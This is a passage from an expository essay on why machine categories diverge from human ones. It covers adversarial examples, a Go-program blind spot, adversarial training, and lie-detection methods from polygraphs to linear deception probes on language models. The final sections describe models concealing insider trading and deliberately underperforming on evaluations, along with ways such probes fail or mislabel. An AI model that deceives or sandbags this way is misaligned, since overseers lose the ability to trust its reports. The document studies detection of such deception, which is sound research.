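A slope of 6.4 means one more percentage point of rabbit adds about 6.4 percentage points to the share of "rabbit" answers. People's boundary was nearer the midpoint than the classifiers' at every setting. The classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier and, apart from AlexNet at some settings, more abruptly. A second series, from elephant to rabbit, gave a broadly similar result with smaller differences. Network design made little difference, and imitating the visual cortex did not help.

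The midpoint, though, is only halfway between two descriptions as the generator encodes them, so it is not a correct answer. The labels may also have skewed the result, because ImageNet has no plain "duck" class. The researchers used "drake" and "red-breasted merganser" instead, and a vaguely duck-like picture may fit neither well. Tired or careless people would also produce a shallower slope. Many of the published slopes lie outside their own confidence intervals, so the order of the slopes is more trustworthy than their exact values.

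Every picture in the series lies on a path from one animal to another. Along that path, the human and network boundaries differ by a few percentage points in how much rabbit the picture contains, which fits the idea of a partial gap. But an attack leaves the path, and a network whose boundary nearly matches people's along it can have another boundary very close by, in a direction nobody would think to test.

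### Average likeness and the worst case

Most of the evidence for this view has the same problem. Like accuracy, a human-likeness score is an average over pictures that nobody chose as an attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this average predicts the worst case. They scored 118 models on 106 benchmarks and attacked them by changing pixel values by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

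A model's average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1 percent of the variation in robust accuracy under the weakest attack, and had no significant relation to it under the stronger ones. Average similarity to recordings from the primate visual cortex explained at most 13 percent. Tests of whether a model prefers shape to texture predicted robust accuracy much better, so some kinds of similarity may help. But on many of the behavioural benchmarks, the more human-like models were easier to fool with the stronger attacks.

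### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go offers a test with an indisputable right answer, because the rules decide whether a group of stones has been lost. A connected group comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it was not a strong player in general. The program let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the program's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. This trick also worked against other leading programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against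 KataGo.

Any decent human player can see that a surrounded ring of stones is in danger. KataGo must have correctly identified which groups were in danger in almost every position that arises between strong players, or it could not have become so strong. Such rings are rare in those games, so self-play had given it little training on them.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. The defenders knew which concept was wrong and had exact rules to supply the right labels, an advantage nobody has when classifying cats or lies.

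KataGo is much smaller than the largest models of 2026 and was trained only on Go, so a model with broader knowledge might not have the same weakness. Still, the case refutes the simplest version of the view, that enough skill at a task removes this kind of error.

### When people disagree

The view also assumes that there is a human category for models to approach. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) designed images to make classifiers disagree. Two people choosing between two labels for one of these images agreed 81.3 percent of the time on average, roughly the rate that a 90 to 10 split on every image would produce. For such images, *h(x)* is better treated as the share of people who choose a label than as a single label. If half of all viewers see a rabbit and a network gives that label with 95 percent confidence,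 the label isn't wrong, but the confidence doesn't reflect the image's ambiguity.

Elsayed and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what the real class of an altered picture is, since it no longer shows an actual scene. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes within the usual budget (up to 8/255) that fooled one model "not infrequently" affected what people saw in similar ways. The standard test counts these as successful attacks, although people may have agreed with the model.

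People sometimes disagree about what an image shows, as with the duck-rabbit drawing, so it isn't always clear whether a classifier's label differs from the human one. In other cases the difference is clear. For example, a classifier may label static as a cat, though no person would see a cat in it.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses a puzzle from Nelson Goodman to question whether human categories should be the standard. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". People expect future emeralds to be green, but the observations alone don't justify that expectation.

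A network may generalise from properties that people don't use, and some of those may be real features of the world that people can't perceive. Buckner suggests that progress in some sciences could come to depend on them. Others may be artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph, which is produced by the camera but can help predict where the sun was. He argues that researchers need a theory to tell the two apart before they trust or dismiss these properties.

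This is a good reason not to treat every pattern humans don't use as a mistake. It applies best where people's labels were only a proxy for some other fact. If a network detects pneumonia that radiologists miss, the course of the illness can confirm the finding. Lying also depends on another fact, what the speaker believed and intended, so a machine could in principle detect lies better than any person.

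## Whether resistance to small changes brings human categories

If networks classify differently from people because they rely on fragile features, a network that cannot use those features should rely on the ones people use, and its categories should be close to human ones. If the difference arises because training leaves the boundary undetermined away from the examples, making a network resist small changes to its training examples should have little effect on how it classifies other inputs. Researchers can test these predictions because they know how to make networks much more resistant to small changes.

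### Training against the worst case

The usual method is adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images. Ordinary training looks for weights *θ* that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the most damaging change within the budget:

minimise over *θ* the average of [the maximum over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L(x + δ, y; θ)*].

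The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's search, and the minimisation outside them is the training. A computer alternates between the two. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), it first holds the weights fixed and takes ten gradient steps of up to 2/255 each to find a damaging change of at most 8/255. It then holds the altered picture fixed and adjusts the weights so that the network gives the picture its original label. With the search, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

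Adversarial training also tends to reduce ordinary accuracy, as ignoring the fur did in the invented cat-and-dog example. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss in real networks by comparing robust ones with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar design.

| Pictures and budget | Robust networks | Average ordinary accuracy | Average loss compared with ordinary training | Average robust accuracy |
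|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 46.7% |

For about half of the networks, Bunzel had no published figure for the exact design and used the figure for a related design. When the comparison includes only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points, and the other losses change by about half a point or less. Only two robust networks did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

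Robust accuracy has improved a lot since the first adversarially trained networks, but progress at the top has slowed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' 2018 CIFAR-10 network scores 44.04 percent. The leader, which Bartoldson and colleagues built in 2024, scores 73.71 percent and labels 93.68 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. Another network scored 75.28 percent on AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10 percent.

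On ImageNet, where attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel value by only 4/255 of its range, one of the best networks correctly labelled 79.7 percent of a sample of 1,000 photographs without an attack and 62.3 percent under attack.

### A ceiling near 90 percent

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether bigger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem for CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures. For pictures of perfect quality, their main formula for the loss is

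*L* = *A*/*Nᵅ* + *B*/*Dᵝ* + *E*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but *E* remains. Converted into accuracy, the formula levels off near 90 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time.

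To find out why the limit was below 100 percent, they examined the 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions and got about 64 percent right on average. If people got all the other pictures right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 percent, close to the limit from the formula.

The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, meaning the attacked version no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39 percent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 percent and the human estimate to 96.46 percent.

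The close match between the two limits could be a coincidence. Only three people took part, all from the research team. The attacks also targeted the network, so 90.46 percent is not how well people would do under a direct attack on human vision. An attack on a different network would produce a different number of invalid pictures. Even so, 1,902 of the network's failures were on pictures that the team judged valid, so the best robust network under attack still disagrees with people on about 19 percent of the test pictures.

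### Changes that people can see

An attack on an ordinary network usually adds what looks like faint static, while one on a robust network often adds something recognisable, such as parts of the target animal. One would expect this if adversarial training had removed the fragile features and left mainly those that people use.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how people categorised photographs altered using either an ordinary network or a robust one of the same design. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories. The largest changes had a straight-line distance of 30, which is about 20 per colour value on the scale of 0 to 255 when spread evenly over all 150,528 values.

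Changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. With the robust network, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Blending in a real picture from the target category, within the same distance limit, did not have this effect. The results did not depend much on whether people saw the pictures for 100 or 800 milliseconds.

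The robust network was trained with a budget of only 3, a tenth of the distance in the main results. The larger changes still affected people and the network in similar ways, which suggests that training at least partly determines the boundary beyond its budget. The match was imperfect, since people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did to be misled equally often.

The experiment also tested only paths generated with the robust network. People and the network may both switch from "dog" to "bird" along one path and still classify many other pictures differently. When Gaziv and colleagues started from noise, people chose the target category 70 percent of the time, but for some categories the pictures were often unconvincing. Someone who has to choose among nine animals may pick "bird" without seeing a bird in the picture.

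### A defence that failed on re-testing

A network may not be robust even if the changes that alter its label look meaningful to people. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, describes a network that receives several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions. Small classifiers attached to its inner layers each score the classes, and a rule combines the scores so that no single layer can determine the label. The method seemed to make networks robust without adversarial training, and a search for a "cat" that started from a blank image produced cat-like features.

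Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested the defense in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. An early version of their report put the robust accuracy near zero, but their code had a bug. Each of up to 20 rounds started from the picture the previous round had altered, so the total change could reach 160/255 instead of 8/255. Fort found the bug and documented it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The table gives the corrected results. Each of its last three rows adds to the attack in the row above.

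| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that simply averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The noise and the combining rule had made the gradient a poor guide to nearby wrong labels, a problem called gradient masking, so AutoAttack had missed many harmful changes within the budget. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test pictures and the publicly available version of the network. For a stronger version, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100, still less than half of AutoAttack's estimate.

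To show that some of the remaining failures weren't real, Fort gave a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. The audience mostly agreed with the network that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own successful changes looked meaningful.

### Pictures that are the same to a network

A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. Colour scientists use the term metamers for stimuli that differ physically but can't be told apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

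Researchers recorded a network's activity at one layer while it processed a photograph. They then made a metamer of the photograph by altering an image of pure noise, using gradient descent, until it produced nearly the same activity at that layer. Later layers receive only that activity, so they also respond almost identically, and the network gives both images the same label. If the network were insensitive only to differences that don't affect how people name an object, people should recognise the photographed object in the metamer.

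People could recognise metamers from the early layers of ten ordinarily trained networks, but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in all five networks tested, but training on random changes of the same size did not. Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. The test was also fairly lenient, because people chose from only 16 categories and could sometimes guess correctly from a badly distorted picture.

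Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a sample this small could have missed a modest relationship. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks that were about equally robust. One smoothed its internal signals before shrinking them, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more easily.

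Adversarial training penalises a network for changing its label when people would keep theirs, but it does so only near the training photographs. A metamer shows the reverse error, in which the network keeps its label although people no longer see the object. The search for a metamer starts from noise, so it can also end far from any photograph. The undetermined-boundary view predicts errors there, and Salvatore and colleagues likewise found that even very robust networks assign a far wider range of images to a class than the natural photographs in it.

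Metamers that people couldn't recognise also tended to be unrecognisable to other networks. This suggests that much of what a network wrongly ignores is specific to that network. If people failed to recognise the metamers because every network had learned the same non-human features from the data, other networks should have recognised them more often than people did.

### When stability goes too far

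A network can also become too stable. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways in which a network and people can part company after a change from *x* to *x′*:

- Too much sensitivity: *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*, but *h(x′)* = *h(x)*.
- Too much invariance: *f(x′)* = *f(x)*, but *h(x′)* ≠ *h(x)*.

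Let *ε\*(x)* be the size of the smallest change that makes people give *x* a different label. If the training budget is below *ε\**, the network may still react to larger changes that people consider harmless. If the budget is above *ε\**, the network is trained to ignore a change that matters to people. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. One change replaces the bird with a pineapple and another adds noise that is hard to see, but both have the same straight-line distance from the original, so no limit on that distance can exclude the first and allow the second.

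A better measure of distance would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. They suppose a measure that places every picture closer to all pictures with the same human label than to any picture with a different one. A computer could then classify any picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example, as long as it had at least one example of each class.

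Researchers tested the trade-off on handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program altered 100 digits to look more like similar digits of another class, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70 percent of them agreed on a digit different from the original for 37 percent of the program's images and 88 percent of the hand-edited ones.

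A mathematical proof guarantees that one network labels at least 87 percent of the test digits correctly after any change of up to 0.4. The proof is valid, but it assumes that such changes never alter the correct label. The network kept the original label for 96 percent of the program's images, but its labels matched people's on only 63 percent of those images and on 12 percent of the hand-edited ones.

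An ordinary network matched people's new labels more often than the robust networks did. With changes of up to 0.3, the program altered people's label for 21 digits. The ordinary network gave the new label for a third of them, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size gave it for none.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly-robust" features, which predict the label in a data set and withstand large changes but are not what people mean by the category. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in this data set, although people can write an 8 in thin or thick strokes. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the feature view, because removing every fragile feature may still leave features that people don't use.

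A change of 0.4 is almost 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the result for digits may exaggerate the problem for photographs. But the 727 invalid pictures show that a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to alter what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create such pictures, in which case adversarial training teaches the network labels that people would reject.

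### Pictures that divide robust classifiers

Reznik and colleagues directly tested the categories of four robust, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers by searching for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. An earlier study had done this by altering pixels, but when both networks were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the resulting pictures. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched the outputs of an image generator, which tend to contain object-like shapes.

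The search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator. To make one classifier see class *A* and the other class *B*, it minimised

−log *p*₁(*A* | *x*) − log *p*₂(*B* | *x*),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign. The sum is close to zero only if both classifiers are nearly certain of their different answers. The search used an evolutionary method, which tries a group of candidates, favours the best and repeats. It needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not mislead it.

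The experiment used 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of a pair of classifiers and an ordered pair of different classes. Four classifiers gave six pairs, and eight classes (such as lion, tailed frog and race car) gave 56 ordered pairs. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, choosing between the two classes without a time limit and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Every picture received ten judgements.

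| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people on pictures that targeted it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

None of these agreement figures differs significantly from 50 percent, the rate expected by chance. Ambiguous pictures don't explain this, because agreement was still only 45.3 to 54.5 percent on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, and 48.0 to 52.6 percent on answers that people called certain.

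To estimate the noise ceiling, Reznik and colleagues predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine people who judged the picture. The prediction was right 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, depending on which classifier the pictures targeted. This is a lower bound on the ceiling. If ten people split five to five, for example, the other nine always favor the opposite answer by five to four, so the method is wrong every time, although a coin toss would be right half the time. Including the person's own answer in the majority gives an upper bound, because it makes prediction slightly too easy. On the full set of pictures, the two bounds were 85.9 and 88.1 percent.

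The design guaranteed that the four scores in the table would average 50 percent, because the two targeted classifiers always give opposite answers and each human answer therefore matches exactly one of them. But it did not fix any single classifier's score. If one classifier had matched people as well as the majority does, it would have scored about 86 percent and the other three about 38 percent on average. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating participants whose answers followed one classifier's predictions, and that classifier scored between 85.5 and 87.9 percent.

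The result therefore shows that none of the four classifiers is clearly more human-like than the others, but it doesn't show how far their categories are from human ones. Four classifiers equally close to human categories would all score about 50 percent, however close they were, because the search looks for pictures on which one of them has to be wrong. The search does show that robust classifiers can be confidently wrong about pictures on which people largely agree.

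The pictures also allow a test of classifiers that the search did not target. The four original classifiers agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time on pictures made to divide other pairs. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time on average, ranging from 60.7 to 73.2 percent. Two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The classifiers clearly share something with people, but each agrees with people less often than people agree with one another.

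Among the 17 classifiers, agreement with people was not significantly related to size, ordinary accuracy or robust accuracy, though 17 is too few to rule out a moderate relation. With confidence taken into account, agreement was weak for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L even on the pictures that targeted them, at 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Reznik and colleagues note several limits. All the classifiers came from work on one kind of robustness, to changes of up to 4/255 per colour value on ImageNet. They differed in design, data and training method, so the study can't show why some agreed with people more than others. It tested only one trained copy of each, so an error may come from that copy rather than the design. Individual people may also have blind spots, which nobody can search for in the same way. A further gap is that the study included no ordinarily trained classifiers, so it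 can't show whether adversarial training brought these ones closer to people.

### How to separate the explanations

The results with digits and metamers contradict the idea that human categories will appear once the fragile features are gone. Supporters of the feature view can still say that today's robust networks withstand only small changes, so many features that larger changes would disrupt remain. They can also point out that attacks on robust networks change what people see, while attacks on ordinary networks hardly do.

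The undetermined-boundary view fits the new pictures better. Adversarial training constrains labels only close to photographs, and Reznik and colleagues searched beyond that region. Pairs of the 17 classifiers agreed with each other on 67.2 percent of the pictures, no more than they agreed with people. If the classifiers all relied on the same non-human features, they should have agreed with each other more. But this comparison is biased, because the researchers selected pictures that divide robust classifiers. Also, if the boundary were completely undetermined in the region they searched, agreement with people would be near 50 percent, and it was well above that.

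Those who think the gap is partial and shrinking can cite the same 67.3 percent. They can also cite the earlier study with altered pixels, in which people mostly agreed with the robust network when the other network was ordinary. But they need evidence that better networks agree more with people on such pictures, and the results from the 17 classifiers don't provide it.

A more decisive experiment would train many copies of one design on the same photographs, starting from different random weights, and use adversarial training for half of them. Researchers would search for pictures that one copy mislabels but people label consistently, then show them to the other copies. If the other copies labeled the pictures as people do, the error would come from a part of the first copy's boundary that the training data left undetermined. If they made the same mistake, the data would be the more likely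 source. That would not prove that the copies had learned useful features, since Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data can also cause networks to form the same accidental overlaps.

To settle this, researchers could then add some of the pictures, with human labels, to the training data and retrain the copies. If the mistakes came from features that help on ordinary photographs, correcting them should reduce accuracy on those photographs, but if the boundary had merely been undetermined, the copies should be able to correct it with little loss of accuracy. Repeating the experiment with larger networks and broader data, while holding robust accuracy constant, would show whether the gap closes as networks improve.

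## Whether measuring something closer to lying closes the gap

A polygraph measures arousal, so it misjudges calm liars and nervous truth-tellers. An obvious remedy is to measure something closer to lying. Liars believe something other than what they say, so researchers have looked for signs that a person knows what he denies knowing, first in skin and breathing responses and later in brain activity. With language models, researchers can read the internal numbers the model uses to produce its answer.

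### Reacting to the stolen watch

In a concealed-information test, the examiner asks multiple-choice questions about details that only the culprit and the police should know, rather than asking whether the suspect committed the crime. One question might be whether the stolen item was a gold watch, a diamond ring or a pearl necklace. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, explains that people react more strongly to items that mean something to them. Their skin conducts electricity better, their heart slows and their breathing becomes shallower. If the watch was stolen, the culprit should therefore react most to it, while an innocent person has no reason to single it out.

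Nerves matter much less in this test, because a frightened innocent person is about equally frightened by every option. The examiner can also calculate the risk of a false accusation. With five options per question, an innocent person's strongest reaction falls on the true detail one time in five. If the examiner asks six questions and infers knowledge when this happens on at least four, about 1.7 percent of innocent people fail. Nobody can make such a calculation for the comparison question test, since honest suspects react to accusations too.

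In an early experiment that Ben-Shakhar describes, the test caught 88 percent of the people who had committed a mock crime and accused none of the others. A later analysis of many laboratory studies found an average separation of 1.73 standard deviations for skin conductance. That gives an accuracy index of about 0.89 in the two-curve model from the spy example, almost the same as the 0.90 that the National Research Council assumed for the polygraph. The test's main advantage seems to be that it protects innocent people. In two studies of Israeli police cases, only 2 and 5 percent of the innocent failed, but 42 and 20 percent of the guilty passed. The examiners asked only around two questions per case, which may explain many of the misses.

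Recognizing a detail of a crime is different from lying about it, though. An innocent man who read about the watch in a newspaper knows the detail, and a burglar who grabbed a bag in the dark may not. Researchers have tried to measure something closer to lying by changing the question from "Was Mr X killed with a knife?" to "Did you kill Mr X with a knife?" With the new wording, a murderer who answers no is lying, while an innocent person who has heard about the knife and answers no is telling the truth. If the body reacted to the lie, this innocent person would pass. In one experiment, the new wording reduced false accusations of informed innocent people, but half of these people still failed. In another, it made no difference.

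Countermeasures also still work, because the score is again a difference between two reactions. A guilty person can lower it by reacting more to the neutral options, much as he would with comparison questions. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (1996), Honts, Devitt and colleagues tested this with 40 people in a mock-crime experiment. They explained the test to some of those who knew the crime details and trained them either to press their toes to the floor or to count backward by sevens. Everyone could earn money by appearing truthful. Both methods made the test less accurate, though counting had a smaller effect. Breathing may be harder to fake than sweating, since Ben-Shakhar reports that countermeasures weaken the skin measure but not the breathing measure.

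### Brain waves and brain scans

Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a brain wave called the P300, which appears 300 milliseconds to one second after a rare and meaningful stimulus. Examiners use it as they use sweat, comparing the response to the crime detail with the response to neutral items. One early version identified 90 percent of the people who had the knowledge and raised no false alarms, according to *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen across the whole brain as a sign of which regions are active.

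The table shows how countermeasures affected four tests. The first and last rows come from the review *Evidence of memory from brain data*, the second from *Lying in the scanner* (2011), and the third from *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, 2019).

| What people concealed | Method | Without countermeasures | With countermeasures |
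|---|---|---|---|
| Details of a mock crime | Brain waves | over 90% detected | over 80% detected |
| Their own date of birth | fMRI | 100% accuracy | 33% accuracy |
| A secret digit | fMRI | accuracy index 0.86 | accuracy index 0.71 |
| Which faces they had seen before | fMRI | well above chance | chance |

The brain-wave test in the first row held up best, but its inventors designed it to resist countermeasures, and most of the research on it comes from their own laboratory. The people in the second row made tiny finger and toe movements, which a scan can reveal because they involve the brain's motor areas. Hsu and colleagues therefore tested a purely mental countermeasure, in which 20 students shifted their attention to make the secret digit less meaningful and the other digits more meaningful. This reduced accuracy when the researchers used seven brain regions chosen in advance. A classifier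 that used the whole brain was less accurate without the countermeasure, and its accuracy did not fall significantly with it, although 20 people are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

Better test designs can make faking harder. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures*, told people during the test how well they were hiding their knowledge. Countermeasures weakened the brain's response to the concealed item, but the response to the feedback still gave an accuracy index of 0.86. Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014), in *Countering Countermeasures*, flashed items so quickly that people could hardly see the ones they didn't know, leaving little time for countermeasures.

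These designs do not protect an innocent person who knows the details of the crime. In one brain-wave study in the review, people who had learned the details of a mock crime without committing it were "essentially indistinguishable" from those who had committed it.

Before anyone tried countermeasures in the experiment with faces, a classifier could tell with 83 percent accuracy whether a person was looking at a face he correctly remembered or one he correctly judged to be new. When people misremembered, it did little better than chance at telling whether they had really seen the face. The classifier had learned to detect the feeling of recognition rather than whether the person had seen the face before. This is a failure for a court that wants to know what happened, but it is closer to a success for a lie detector, because a witness who sincerely remembers a face she never saw is not lying.

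Scanner studies have another problem with their labels. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a brief on neuroscience and law, asks whether a volunteer who follows an instruction to lie is lying at all. Hsu and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the students that the experimenter did not know the digit and would try to work it out from their scans, so the students at least believed they were deceiving someone.

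### A direction inside a language model

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token every layer of its network computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record all the activations, whereas a brain scan only shows blood flow in blocks of tissue two or three millimetres wide. Researchers commonly say that a model lies if it states something it believes to be false, and they usually determine what it believes by asking it the same question in a neutral setting. Their definition leaves out the intention to deceive, which the ordinary definition of lying includes.

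The simplest detector is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) describes one for Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build it. Researchers take a simple statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and enter it twice as the model's own answer, once with instructions to pretend to be an honest person and once with instructions to pretend to be a deceptive one. They label the copies "honest" and "deceptive" and record the activations at one layer for every token except the last five. They drop those five so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true.

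Logistic regression, the method behind PolyScore, then finds the weights that best separate the two sets of activations. Geometrically, the weights are a direction in the space of activations, and a token's score measures how far its activations lie along that direction:

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *wₙaₙ*,

where the *a*'s are the activations and the *w*'s the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer had only two activations, which averaged 2 and 5 under the honest instruction and 4 and 5 under the deceptive one. The second activation is no help, so the direction would point along the first. To judge a new answer, the researchers average the scores of its tokens and compare the result with a threshold, which they set so that only 1 percent of ordinary, harmless answers exceed it.

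Researchers report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, and it is the same measure as the polygraph's accuracy index. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Apollo's probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The result was impressive because these scenarios looked nothing like the statements in the training data.

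Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1 percent. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the published code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of the averages for whole answers. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96 to 73.2 percent. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

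If ten of 10,000 answers were deceptive, the corrected probe would flag about seven of them and about 100 honest ones.

### Deception, or talk of deception

The two examples in each training pair contain identical words, and the label records only which instruction the model received. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) points out that a probe trained on such data can learn any difference in style that the instructions produce, whether or not it is related to deception.

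Apollo Research's probe sometimes fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. It also fired far more on honest answers in the deception scenarios than on ordinary answers unrelated to deception, so Apollo suggested that it may partly detect text about deception. The 1 percent false positive rate is for ordinary answers, and honest conversations about fraud or secrets would probably trigger more false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues add that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

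They also tried Apollo's recipe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 when the instructions told the model to lie about itself, but 0.374 on a set in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned. This is worse than chance, since the probe scored the honest answer as more deceptive in 63 percent of random pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer.

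Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of training statements explained only 2.5 percent. When they used the test results to pick the best instructions for each kind of deception, the average rose to 0.797. Choosing this way makes the figure optimistic, but the increase still suggests that the probes had learned particular kinds of deception more than deception in general.

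### Half the lies for training, half for testing

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study published by Anthropic. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings in which models contradicted what they had said when asked neutrally. Some models denied abilities they had, some agreed with a user's mistake, and some invented a reason for an answer they had picked because someone had marked it with a star. The researchers then retrained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had just lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

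AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model that had no such training. Neither longer training nor combining more kinds of data closed the gap. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters worked well on models that pretended to be bad at chess, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did.

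Their labels may be part of the problem. About a quarter of them changed after a stronger model, GPT-5, reviewed the candidate lies with the correct answers in view. Some of the remaining "lies" may not be lies either. A model that picks the starred answer and then gives another reason may have no access to why it picked it. In that case it is making up an explanation without concealing anything, so there is no lie for a detector to learn to find.

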